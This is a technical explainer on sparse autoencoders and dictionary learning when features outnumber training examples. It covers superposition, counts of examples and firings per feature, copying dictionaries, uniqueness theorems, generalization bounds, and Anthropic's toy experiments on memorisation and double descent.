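# Sparse dictionary learning when features outnumber training examples

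## What a sparse dictionary is and how to count its training data

Sparse dictionary learning uses data to learn a large set of elements, called a dictionary, and describes each data item as a sum of a few of them. Researchers have applied it to images and signals since the 1990s. Its best-known use today is in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute internally. There, the data items are snapshots of a network's internal state, and the elements are called features. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks each snapshot into features and reconstructs it from them.

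Most published dictionaries have far more training examples than features. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fitted 16 million features to the internal states of GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), or 2,500 tokens per feature. With a small or narrow dataset, features can outnumber examples, and some features can then represent a single memorised example instead of a recurring pattern. The severity of the shortage depends partly on what counts as an example.

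### Activation vectors and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers. For each token that a language model reads, each layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. The network's design fixes its length, d. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer language model in which d was 512. Many of these 512 numbers, or neurons, track more than one thing. The paper describes a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

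A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing each feature as its own direction in the d-dimensional space instead of as its own neuron. More than d directions cannot all be orthogonal, so some overlap, and a reading of one feature picks up interference from others.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of why this can still work, in which three features fit into two dimensions as long as they seldom occur together. Each feature is an arrow of length 1 in a plane, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 3, the network's state is three times the first arrow. The dot products of that state with the three arrows are 3, −1.5 and −1.5. Setting the negative values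 to zero leaves 3, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. But if all three features are equally active, the arrows cancel, and no method can tell the result from an input with no active features.

That condition is plausible for text and images. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that a whole dataset may span many concepts, but a single sentence or image often contains very few. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large trained networks, and Shi and colleagues list cases that fit it badly, such as days and months, which some models represent around a circle. SAEs are built on the assumption that each feature corresponds to one direction.

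### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector

Write x for an activation vector and F for the number of features in the dictionary. The assumption is that x is roughly a fixed offset plus a few directions, each multiplied by a strength:

x ≈ b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_F w_F

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector of length d scaled to norm 1, and zᵢ is the strength of that feature on this input. Nearly all the strengths are zero, and a feature fires on x when its strength is above zero. The encoder computes the strengths from x, and the decoder adds the directions back up to give a reconstruction x̂:

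z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Wz + b

E is a matrix with F rows and d columns. W has d rows and F columns, and its columns are the directions wᵢ. The vector c holds one number per feature and acts as a threshold. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts E, W, b and c together to bring x̂ close to x.

Closeness alone is too weak a demand. With F larger than d there are normally endless ways to rebuild x exactly from many features at once. The older remedy, the L1 penalty, adds the sum of the strengths to the squared error:

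loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_F)

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The penalty also distorts the strengths. Suppose a feature's direction is correct and at right angles to those of the other active features. Lowering its strength by ε from the true value adds ε² to the squared error and takes λε off the penalty, so the loss is lowest when the strength is too small by λ/2.

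Gao and colleagues use TopK instead. The encoder keeps the k largest of its F values and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses k directly and the loss is just the squared error. If the encoder's values are 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.8 and k is 2, TopK keeps 3.0 and 1.2, while ReLU would also keep 0.4. BatchTopK, a common variant, keeps an average of k features active per vector across a batch, so a complicated vector can use more features than a simple one. In an L1 dictionary, the researcher doesn't set k in advance, and k means the measured average number of active features per vector.

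Under all these rules, reconstruction error changes a feature's weights only through the vectors on which the feature fires. On every other vector, the feature's strength is zero, and so are the gradients for its row of E and its column of W. A feature that no longer fires on any vector is called dead, and stays dead unless the training recipe includes a way to revive it.

### Overfitting is one problem, finding the true features another

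Training lowers the average loss on a sample of N vectors, but the aim is to lower the population loss, which is the average over all the vectors the network would produce. Here, overfitting means that the dictionary reconstructs the training vectors well but does worse on held-out data, which was not used to train the dictionary or to choose and label its features. Bricken and colleagues report significant trouble with overfitting in the standard dictionary-learning methods they tried before SAEs.

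A dictionary can be free of any such gap and still miss the true features, the directions that generated the data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a result that keeps the two matters apart. Let a be the largest difference, over all possible dictionaries, between sample loss and population loss. Let η be the amount by which training falls short of the best loss attainable on the sample. The trained dictionary's population loss is at most a above its sample loss. Its sample loss is at most η above that of the ideal dictionary, the one with the lowest population loss. The ideal dictionary's sample loss is in turn at most a above its own population loss. Adding these up gives

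population loss of the trained dictionary ≤ lowest possible population loss + 2a + η

More data shrink a and better optimisation shrinks η, but neither guarantees anything about the directions of the features. Ghosh and colleagues need a further assumption, called identifiability, to show that a dictionary trained on part of the data ends up with the same features as one trained on all of it. They assume that every dictionary with the lowest population loss contains the same features, apart from their order.

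Identifiability can fail however large N is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, states that without additional assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two true features that always occur together. Shi and colleagues work through a less extreme case, due to David Chanin and colleagues, in which feature 2 occurs only with feature 1, but feature 1 also occurs alone. Both features have strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. On a vector that contains both, the true dictionary uses two features, whose strengths add up to 2. An altered dictionary, which replaces the direction of feature 2 with the sum of the two directions scaled to length 1, reconstructs the same vector with one feature of strength √2, about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct training and held-out data perfectly, but the wrong one has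 the lower L1 penalty. So although low held-out error is good evidence that reconstruction carries over to new data, it is poor evidence that the features are the true ones.

### Examples per feature and firings per feature

Two ratios make it possible to compare dictionaries of very different sizes. *Examples per feature* is N/F, which is below 1 when features outnumber training examples. This ratio does not include the vector length d because d cancels when data values are divided by weights. The data contain Nd numbers and the encoder and decoder matrices together contain 2Fd weights, so there are N/2F data values per weight for any d.

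*Firings per feature* is the average number of training vectors that help determine one feature's direction. Each of the N vectors activates k of the F features, so this average is Nk/F.

With 10,000 vectors, 16,384 features and k = 32, there are 0.61 examples per feature (10,000/16,384) but about 20 firings per feature (10,000 × 32/16,384). About 20 vectors contribute to an average feature, so it need not be a copy of a single example. Twenty is still a small number of vectors for estimating a direction in a space of several hundred or several thousand dimensions.

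The average also hides large differences between features. In one dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined, firing rates clustered around one token in 100,000 and one token in 10 million. They could interpret almost none of the features in the rarer group, which they suspect is a by-product of SAE training. Even at the more common rate, a pattern has only about a one in ten chance of appearing among 10,000 independent vectors. It would appear about 80,000 times in the 8 billion training points that Bricken and colleagues used.

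Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew more slowly than the dictionary did, roughly as F to the power 0.65 for GPT-4. At fixed k, the second ratio, firings per feature, then falls as F to the power −0.35, or by more than half for every tenfold increase in F. They note that the trend must break at some point, because otherwise the number of tokens from which each feature receives a gradient would approach zero.

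### What counts as an example

Both ratios use the raw token count N, which can easily overstate the amount of independent data. Tokens from one document share a subject, a language and usually an author, so they are not independent draws. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that SAEs nonetheless treat the concepts behind successive tokens as independent. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides direct evidence of the dependence. On held-out text, feature activations from earlier tokens improved the reconstruction of later tokens, but only in natural sequences.

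This dependence reduces the effective number of examples more for some features than for others. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) models each activation vector as a function of high-level variables, which stay nearly constant through a sequence, and low-level variables, which are specific to the token. The commas in one document may be close to separate examples for a feature that responds to commas, but for a feature that responds to court rulings, a 500-token ruling is nearer to one example repeated 500 times.

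Suppose a researcher trains a dictionary of 16,384 features on 2,000 documents of 500 tokens each. The number of training examples, N, is one million if each token counts as an example, which gives about 61 examples per feature. If each document counts as one example instead, N is 2,000, or about 0.12 per feature, and the features outnumber the examples.

Survey statisticians correct for clustered samples of this kind by dividing N by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. With m = 500 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the million tokens are equivalent to about 20,000 independent ones, or 1.2 per feature. The formula is for estimating averages and does not carry over exactly to dictionaries, but it gives a sense of how much correlation within clusters can reduce the effective number of examples per feature.

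Two valid ways of counting the training examples in a corpus can give very different numbers. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) compares dictionaries of 65,536 features on a stream of exactly one billion tokens. An SAE that encodes single tokens has about 15,300 examples per feature. The chunk-level task in the same comparison uses longer stretches of text, so the stream yields only 2,520,159 training pairs, or 38 per feature.

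Images raise the same difficulty, since patches cut from one photograph share its scene and lighting, and two neighbouring patches of sky may be nearly identical. Shuffling tokens before training does not remove the difficulty, because they still come from the same number of documents. Repeated epochs (further passes over the same data) add training steps but no new vectors, so N should count each vector once. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this complication by using each selected activation only once.

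### Comparing two dictionaries

A common check on a feature is to train a second dictionary, on other data or from another random seed, and look for the feature there. This requires a measure of similarity and a rule for pairing features across the two dictionaries. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. For vectors of length 1, it equals the dot product. The pairing rule is necessary because features have no natural order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling an SAE's features makes its weights look quite different but doesn't change the function it computes.

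Suppose two dictionaries, A and B, each have three features in three-dimensional space. Dictionary A contains a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a₃ = (0, 0, 1). Dictionary B contains b₁ = (0, 0, 1), b₂ = (0.96, 0.28, 0) and b₃ = (0, 1, 0). All six vectors have length 1, and their cosine similarities are as follows.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
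| a₃ | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest rule matches each feature in A to its nearest neighbour in B. The similarities are then 0.96, 0.94 and 1.00, and their average of 0.97 makes the dictionaries look almost identical, even though a₁ and a₂ are both matched to b₂ and b₃ has no partner. One-to-one matching prevents this by using each feature only once. Of the six possible pairings, the one with the highest total similarity matches a₁ to b₂, a₂ to b₃ and a₃ to b₁, and the average drops to 0.85. With 16,384 features there are too many pairings to list, but the Hungarian algorithm (1955) finds the best one efficiently.

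Researchers often call a feature matched if the cosine reaches 0.7. At that threshold, one-to-one matching finds counterparts for two of the three features in A, while nearest-neighbour matching finds them for all three. Published rules vary. Paulo and Belrose run the matching separately on encoder and decoder weights, and count a feature as shared only if both runs select the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) accepts any feature in the other dictionary whose decoder direction reaches the threshold. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a nearest-neighbour fraction and the strict count. In the dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose compared, nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching gave almost the same answer. The two should differ more when a dictionary contains many near-duplicates,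 such as a₁ and a₂ above, which have a cosine of 0.8.

How often two random directions resemble each other depends on the dimension d. In three dimensions, 15 per cent of random pairs have a cosine of 0.7 or more. In 512 dimensions, random cosines have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a cosine of 0.7 practically never occurs by chance. An average matched cosine is harder to interpret, because the matching algorithm picks the best of many chance resemblances and gives a positive average even for unrelated dictionaries. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physical equations, therefore reports the same average for two random dictionaries of equal size as a baseline.

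## The dictionary that copies its data: what the mathematics allows

A dictionary with at least as many features as training vectors can reconstruct its training data perfectly by storing each vector as a feature, without finding any pattern in the data. Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010), in *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, call this an obvious algorithm and expect it to do poorly on new data.

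### Storing every training vector

Suppose that F is at least N and the offset b is zero. Let feature i have the direction of the i-th training vector, so that wᵢ = xᵢ/‖xᵢ‖. Then xᵢ = ‖xᵢ‖wᵢ, so feature i alone reconstructs xᵢ exactly. The training error is therefore zero at k = 1, the sparsest setting. The remaining F − N features are dead, meaning they never fire. With 10,000 vectors and 16,384 features, the dictionary has 10,000 datapoint features, each representing one training example, and 6,384 dead features.

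An SAE must also compute the strengths with its encoder, and a TopK encoder with k = 1 can do this. Let row i of the encoder matrix E be wᵢ, with a threshold of zero. For the training vector xᵢ, the encoder's value for feature j is then ‖xᵢ‖ times the cosine between xᵢ and wⱼ. That cosine is 1 for feature i and smaller for any feature with a different direction. Feature i therefore has the largest value, ‖xᵢ‖, which is the strength required. If two training vectors share a direction, one feature serves both. Giving the unused features rows of zeros and very negative thresholds keeps them from being selected.

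With k = 64, the same encoder would keep 63 more values, and the decoder would add 63 unwanted directions. To prevent this, the thresholds would have to push those values to zero or below, and a ReLU would have to remove them. A plain ReLU encoder has to meet the same requirement. Each training vector needs a row of E and a threshold that together give a positive value on that vector and zero or less on all the others. This means a flat boundary must separate each vector from the rest of the data (linear separability). Scaling the row and threshold together then gives the right strength.

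The three vectors (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) are not separable. The middle one is the average of the other two, so the encoder's value on it, before the ReLU, is the average of its values on the other two. Any feature that fires on the middle vector therefore also fires on at least one of the others. TopK can still copy all three. Its encoder values are 2, 1.41 and 0 on the first vector and 1, 1.41 and 1 on the second, so each vector's own feature always has the largest value. Distinct vectors of equal length are always separable, because no point on a sphere is an average of other points on it. Independent random vectors in several hundred dimensions are almost always separable too.

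On new data, the copying dictionary amounts to a nearest-neighbour method. TopK finds the stored direction with the largest cosine to the new vector and multiplies it by the inner product. Take a new vector x of length 1 whose largest cosine, with the stored direction w, is 0.6. The reconstruction is 0.6w, and the squared error is

‖x − 0.6w‖² = 1 − 2(0.6)(0.6) + 0.36 = 0.64

The dictionary misses 64 per cent of the squared length, leaving an error vector of length 0.8. In general, the missing share is 1 minus the squared cosine, so to miss only 5 per cent, the dictionary would need a stored neighbour with a cosine of about 0.975. For independent random vectors in 768 dimensions, the best of 16,384 cosines is about 0.14, so the dictionary misses 98 per cent.

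A ReLU encoder can do worse. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and the closest pair of training vectors has a cosine of 0.5. A feature whose encoder row points in its own direction must then give 0 at a cosine of 0.5 and 1 at a cosine of 1. For a new vector at a cosine of 0.6, it gives 0.2, and the squared error rises to 0.80. If some pair of training vectors had a cosine of 0.6 and every feature used the same threshold, no feature would fire on the new vector.

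It takes experiments to tell whether gradient descent finds such a dictionary, though small networks that Anthropic trained on too few examples did learn datapoint features.

### Counting unknowns and equations

Copying is usually just one of many exact solutions when data are scarce, and a count of unknowns shows how many others to expect. A direction of length 1 has d − 1 free coordinates, because the fixed length determines the last one up to its sign. The F features therefore contribute F(d − 1) unknowns. The strengths contribute Nk more. Exact reconstruction imposes one equation for each coordinate of each training vector, or Nd in all. The equations are at least as numerous as the unknowns when

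Nd ≥ F(d − 1) + Nk, or equivalently N ≥ F(d − 1)/(d − k)

For d = 768, k = 64 and F = 16,384, the threshold is about 17,850 vectors. With only 10,000 vectors, there are 13.2 million unknowns and 7.7 million equations, a surplus of 5.5 million unknowns, so exact dictionaries form a continuum. You can shift the features of one slightly, adjust the strengths, and still rebuild every training vector perfectly.

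The ratio (d − 1)/(d − k) is close to 1 unless k is a large fraction of d, so the threshold is usually near one example per feature. At k = 1 the threshold is exactly F, which is also the largest number of vectors in different directions that F features can copy.

Counting equations and unknowns can mislead when the equations are nonlinear, because some may be redundant or contradictory. Sitharam, Tarifi and Wang (2016), in *Combinatorial rigidity of Incidence systems and Application to Dictionary learning*, made the counting argument rigorous with methods developed for deciding whether a framework of bars and joints can flex. Generic data, meaning vectors without special coincidences such as three in one plane, have an exact k-sparse dictionary of F features only if N(d − k) ≤ F(d − 1). At equality, if the pattern of active features is known and suitably balanced, there are finitely many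 such dictionaries and at least one, though a solution may involve complex numbers.

Above the threshold, generic data have no exact dictionary, so a training error of zero would be evidence of sparse structure. When N is F or less, a dictionary that copies the data fits even pure noise perfectly, so zero error is no evidence of structure. An SAE can reach only some of the exact solutions, because its encoder must compute the strengths from x and cannot set them freely, but the copying solution is often among them.

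Passing the threshold does not guarantee finding the true dictionary. We can draw the case F = 3, d = 3, k = 2 the way *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) draws its examples. Only directions matter, so we draw each vector as the point where its line through the origin crosses a flat sheet. All combinations of two features lie on the straight line through those two features. An exact dictionary is then a triangle where every data point lies on at least one side, extended if necessary.

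The formula gives a threshold of six vectors. Two points on each side of the true triangle do fix it locally, because a line through two points cannot move. But there are 15 ways to group six points into three pairs, and each grouping gives three lines and hence another triangle. Without special coincidences, a seventh point on one of the true sides reduces the 15 candidates to three, and an eighth on another side leaves only the true triangle. (These theorems allow negative strengths. An SAE does not, which would rule out some of the 15.)

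With coincidences, even more points may not guarantee a unique solution. Cohen and Gillis draw nine points that lie three to a side on two different triangles. If the nine points are split four, three and two among the sides, the solution is unique. Three other lines can cross the side with four points in at most three places, so they cannot cover all four, and that side must belong to every exact dictionary. The same reasoning then fixes the second and third sides. The two arrangements have the same N, F, d and k, and differ only in how the data are spread over the combinations of features.

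Even with 17,850 vectors, or 70 firings per feature on average, the data cannot determine the direction of a true feature that is absent from all of them.

### What a sparsity penalty selects

Since many dictionaries fit scarce data equally well, something other than the data has to choose among them. An L1 penalty does so, and when F is at least N it chooses the copy. Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008), in *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations*, proved this for dictionaries of unlimited size, and the reason is short. If x is a sum of unit-length directions with strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, the triangle inequality gives

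‖x‖ ≤ z₁ + z₂ + …

No exact reconstruction of x can have a penalty below λ‖x‖. A single feature pointing along x, with strength ‖x‖, attains this minimum. Any exact reconstruction that uses a feature pointing in another direction has a higher penalty. When the loss trades reconstruction error against the penalty, the best solution still uses a feature along x but reduces its strength. For the loss in the previous section, the reduction is λ/2, and vectors shorter than λ/2 get no active feature.

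The preference can be strong. Suppose a vector is the sum of 64 true features at right angles, each with strength 1. The strengths add up to 64 with the true dictionary, while a dictionary that contains a copy of the vector can represent it with a single strength of √64 = 8. The earlier example of two co-occurring features uses the same calculation with 2 in place of 64.

The penalty can therefore reduce a continuum of exact solutions to a single best one, but because this uniqueness comes from the penalty, it is no reason to think the chosen features are true. Bach and colleagues respond by combining the L1 norm with an L2 norm of each feature's strengths across the dataset, which favours smaller dictionaries. TopK has no penalty term to break ties, so below the threshold the random starting weights and the course of training determine which of the possible dictionaries emerges.

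### How many vectors guarantee the true dictionary

Most of the theory covers cases with far more training examples than features. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) gives 200 features and 100,000 training signals as a typical case, or 500 signals per feature. Uniqueness theorems specify how much data is enough to guarantee that every exact dictionary is the true one, up to the order and scale of its features.

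In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) assume that the data contain no noise and that each vector combines at most k of F true features. They also assume the spark condition, under which no two different sets of k-sparse strengths produce the same vector. Equivalently, any 2k features must be linearly independent. Randomly chosen directions satisfy this whenever 2k is at most d, however large F is, so superposition alone is not an obstacle. The condition makes the strengths unique for a given dictionary, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes in its discussion of SAEs, but determining the dictionary itself requires data.

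Their proof considers every possible set of k active features, of which there are C(F, k). For each set, the data include k × C(F, k) vectors that use exactly those features. Any rival dictionary of the same size also has only C(F, k) possible sets, so at least k of these vectors must share one set in the rival dictionary. Those k vectors span the same k-dimensional subspace in both dictionaries. Matching all such subspaces and finding where they intersect identifies the individual features. The argument uses k × C(F, k)² vectors in total, but if the strengths are drawn at random, (k + 1) × C(F, k) are enough with probability one.

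These numbers are enormous. For F = 16,384 and k = 64, C(F, k) is about 10¹⁸⁰. When k = 1, however, N = F vectors suffice if each is a multiple of a different true feature, and copying the data then yields the true dictionary.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the result to noisy data. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered features is at most proportional to the noise. Their construction needs F(k − 1) × C(F, k) + F vectors, and only F well-chosen sets of active features instead of all C(F, k). They cap the size of the learned dictionary, noting that without a cap trivial solutions appear, such as one with as many features as vectors. Below the cap, a dictionary somewhat larger than the true one still recovers part of it. In simulations of small cases, recovery became almost certain with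 a small fraction of the number of vectors that guarantees it. They leave open how many vectors are necessary.

Cohen and Gillis removed the factor C(F, k), but only for dictionaries with no more features than dimensions, and again without noise. For each feature, they look at the training vectors that do not use it. If enough of these are in sufficiently general position, the subspace spanned by the other F − 1 features must appear in every exact dictionary, and together these subspaces determine the features. The condition requires on the order of F³/(F − k)² vectors, which is proportional to F when k is a fixed fraction of F. SAEs normally have more features than dimensions, so the theorem does not cover them.

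In *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning*, Sakata and Kabashima (2013) obtain a threshold of d/(d − k) examples per feature, which matches the simple count as N, F and d grow without limit in fixed proportion. For the running example, this gives about 17,870 vectors. They assume noiseless data, known probability distributions for the true features and strengths, and a learner that makes the best possible use of both. They derive the threshold with the replica method from statistical physics, which is a calculation and not a proof.

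Their analysis also shows that an algorithm can fail to find the dictionary even when there are enough examples to determine it. With half as many dimensions as features and a fifth of the features active, the threshold for having enough information is 1.67 examples per feature. But wrong solutions remain locally stable up to 3.84 examples per feature, so an algorithm that improves its estimate in small steps can get stuck in one. One of these solutions bears no relation to the true dictionary, and it stays locally stable until the number of examples per feature exceeds F/d. For F = 16,384 and d = 768, that is 21 examples per feature, or about 350,000 vectors. This estimate is rough because it applies a theory of large systems to one particular dictionary, but it suggests that training may need far more data than the counting argument implies.

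The results are easier to compare for one small case: 100 features in 100 dimensions, with three active on each vector.

| Result | Training vectors | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Counting argument | 103 | Necessary only, for generic data |
| Sakata and Kabashima | about 103 | No noise, known distributions, ideal learner, very large system |
| Cohen and Gillis | at least 106 | No noise, F no larger than d, well-spread data |
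| Hillar and Sommer, random strengths | 646,800 | No noise, spark condition, every set of three features present |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | 32 million | Small noise, spark condition, capped dictionary size |
| Hillar and Sommer, fixed design | 78 billion | No noise, spark condition, every set of three features present |

The differences come mainly from the assumptions and the methods of proof. The large numbers are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary.

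In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove a uniqueness theorem aimed at SAEs. The theorem allows more features than dimensions, and the number of true features can be unknown. Under their definition, N must be at least the number of true features. The true features must also be nearly orthogonal, and each vector must contain only a small fixed number of them. Two features must rarely occur together, so the fraction of one feature's occurrences that it shares with any other single feature must be well below 1 divided by the square root of the number of true features. With 16,384 true features, that limit is 0.8 per cent. Pairs such as "court" and "judge" would exceed it in almost any corpus.

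The limit also matters in practice. In an experiment with 256 true features in 48 dimensions, where the limit is about 6 per cent, Chen and colleagues found that the share of features their SAE recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that limit. They also prove that a simplified version of their training algorithm finds all the true features if these are random directions and occur about equally often. The proof requires the SAE to have at least about n^1.5 features for n true ones, although fewer were enough in their simulations.

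A related theorem in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that two trained SAEs have nearly the same dictionaries and strengths if both reconstruct a random observation to within a small error and meet several further conditions. The theorem does not apply to a copying dictionary whose error is small only on the training vectors.

### Bounds on held-out error

Generalization bounds concern reconstruction alone, and limit how much worse a dictionary can do on new data than on its training data. The bound of Vainsencher and colleagues applies to data vectors of length 1 and measures error as the length of x − x̂, using the best available strengths for each vector. If the absolute strengths on a vector add up to at most λ, then with high probability every dictionary satisfies

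average error on new data ≤ average training error + √(dF ln(4λ√N) / 2N) + terms of order 1/√N

The main term comes from covering the space of possible dictionaries with a fine grid. A dictionary has dF entries, so the number of grid points grows exponentially with dF. For a dictionary fixed in advance, the average error on N random vectors is typically within about 1/√N of its true average. Training can pick any dictionary, so the guarantee must hold at all grid points at once, which multiplies the 1/√N margin by the square root of the logarithm of the number of grid points. The result is of order √(dF log N / N).

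When N = F, the two cancel and leave √(d ln(4λ√N) / 2), which is about 57 for d = 768, F = 16,384 and λ = 10. Setting all strengths to zero gives an error of 1 on a vector of length 1, so the error can never exceed 1 and the bound rules out nothing. N would have to reach about 80 million, or 4,900 examples per feature, for the bound's main term to fall below 1.

Vainsencher and colleagues give a similar bound for k-sparse strengths, which is closer to the TopK setting, but it requires nearly orthogonal features. The absolute cosines between any feature and any k − 1 others must add up to less than 1. Even a random dictionary in 768 dimensions fails this condition at k = 64, because two random directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.029, and 63 typical ones add up to 1.8.

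*On the Sample Complexity of Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Seibert, Kleinsteuber and colleagues, 2014) derives explicit constants for losses that include a sparsity penalty. For the penalty in its worked example, the bound at N = F = 16,384 and d = 768 is about 100, although the loss cannot exceed 0.5.

An upper bound this loose does not prove that learning fails. It has to hold for every dictionary and every distribution of unit-length data. Seibert and colleagues point out that better estimates may be possible for a particular distribution. The copying dictionary has zero training error but an error of 0.8 on a new vector at cosine 0.6, so a large gap can occur at N = F. A dictionary trained on the same number of strongly patterned vectors could do much better. The formula is just as uninformative for the 16-million-feature GPT-4 dictionary, which had 2,500 tokens per feature. With λ = 10,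 its main term exceeds 1 there for any vector length above about 300, but this does not show that the GPT-4 dictionary overfits.

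## Anthropic's toy networks trained on too few examples

The idea of a datapoint feature comes from an experiment with very small networks. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained the same network on datasets of different sizes. The network stored the examples themselves when there were few of them, and some of the true features when there were many.

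### The set-up

Each input is a synthetic vector with 10,000 coordinates, and each coordinate is one true feature. A feature is absent with probability 0.999 and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1, so an average vector has ten active features. The researchers then rescale every vector to length 1. The network has to pass the vector x through just two hidden dimensions and rebuild it on the other side:

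h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W has two rows and 10,000 columns, and its transpose Wᵀ is the decoder. Column i of W represents feature i as a point in the plane, and h represents a whole example the same way, so both are easy to plot.

Henighan and colleagues trained for 50,000 updates at each number of training examples, N, computing every update on the full training set. They used a weight decay of 0.01, which steadily shrinks the weights. The long training, full batches and falling learning rate all seemed to matter. In some experiments, they trained several networks from different starting weights and kept the one with the lowest training loss.

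To measure how much of the plane an example occupies, they adapted a formula from an earlier article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. The dimensionality of example i is

Dᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

where ĥᵢ is hᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all training examples, including i. An example whose direction overlaps with no other has a dimensionality of 1, and two examples at opposite points have ½ each. For five examples at the corners of a regular pentagon, the squared cosines add up to 2.5, so each has 1/2.5 = 0.4. In general, the corners of a regular polygon with N corners have 2/N each. Using the columns of W in place of the hidden vectors gives the dimensionality of a feature, which is 0 if the network has not learned it.

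### Polygons of examples, then a pentagon of features

For small datasets, the hidden vectors lie at the corners of a regular polygon, one corner per example, and each example has the expected dimensionality of 2/N. The columns of W, one per feature, look disordered when plotted.

A short calculation shows how a polygon can store examples. Two of these vectors share an active feature only about 1 per cent of the time, so a small training set is nearly orthogonal. If it is exactly orthogonal, each coordinate is active in at most one example, because no coordinate is negative. Suppose W maps the N examples to the corners of a regular polygon, each at distance r from the centre. When the input is one of the examples, its coordinates receive a signal proportional to r², and those of any other example receive at most r² cos(360°/N). A negative bias that cancels this second amount sets the outputs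 for all the other examples to zero. The signal left for the input example is r²(1 − cos(360°/N)), which must equal 1 for exact reconstruction.

The polygon's radius is then 1.2 for 5 examples and 22.5 for 100. Henighan and colleagues note that the network could store any number of orthogonal examples if it had unlimited numerical precision. But storing more examples requires a bigger polygon, and therefore bigger weights. In their trained networks, the hidden vectors were longest at around 30 examples.

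From about 5,000 examples, the network instead learns five true features, which have a large dimensionality and form a pentagon, and largely ignores the other 9,995. Most training examples contain at most one of the five, so their hidden vectors trace out a pentagon too. Reconstruction is still very poor, because five of 10,000 equally common features account for only 0.05 per cent of the squared length of an average vector.

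Between these regimes, from roughly 700 to 5,000 examples, neither plot has a clear structure, and test loss rises before falling again. This pattern, in which more data first make a network worse on new inputs, is a form of double descent. Henighan and colleagues averaged over four random training sets per size to check that the rise was not due to chance. At the peak, the test loss was about 1.01, slightly worse than the loss of 1 from always outputting zeros.

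These networks have no label noise, which often contributes to double descent, because the target is the input itself. Henighan and colleagues attribute the bump to the unavoidable error of compressing 10,000 features into two dimensions. They also found the effect when they varied the width of the hidden layer: at some sizes, a larger network or a larger dataset gave a higher test loss. In networks with four hidden dimensions, longer training enlarged the bump and a weight decay of 1.0 removed it.

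### Replications disagree about where the change falls

Two outside researchers repeated the experiment and published their results alongside the paper. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, found the same regimes but could not reproduce the boundaries between them.

| | Original networks | Jermyn's networks |
|---|---|---|
| Polygons of examples break down | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
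| True features appear | about 5,000 examples | about 20,000 examples |
| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | about 5,000 |

Neither side found the cause of the fourfold disagreement over where the transition occurs in the same toy problem. Henighan and colleagues suspect that some training setting differed, and say they care more about the transition's existence than its position. The disagreement matters more to anyone who wants to know how much data is enough.

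Marius Hobbhahn used 1,000 features, each present with probability 0.01. The transition came at datasets one-tenth the size of Anthropic's. Hobbhahn also found double descent with other loss functions and with an added ReLU between the layers.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, used the same reduced problem with 22 dataset sizes from 3 to 40,000. Test loss peaked at 500 examples and then fell, but at 40,000 examples it was 0.9932, marginally worse than the 0.9924 from always predicting the average training vector. This second descent is therefore not evidence that the network learned any true features. The final loss may have been this high because Sun and colleagues made only 3,000 updates. The evidence that the original network learned true features is the pentagon and the feature dimensionalities, and the loss curve adds little.

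### About ten appearances per feature

Jermyn asked what determines the number of examples at which true features appear, and Henighan and colleagues suggested two answers. First, the network may switch to representing true features when it can no longer fit the examples into superposition, for instance because weight decay limits the size of the polygon. Stronger weight decay should then make the switch happen with smaller datasets. Second, each feature may have to occur several times in different combinations before the network can distinguish it from the features that occur with it. The switch should then happen at a fixed number of occurrences per feature, regardless of how rare the feature is.

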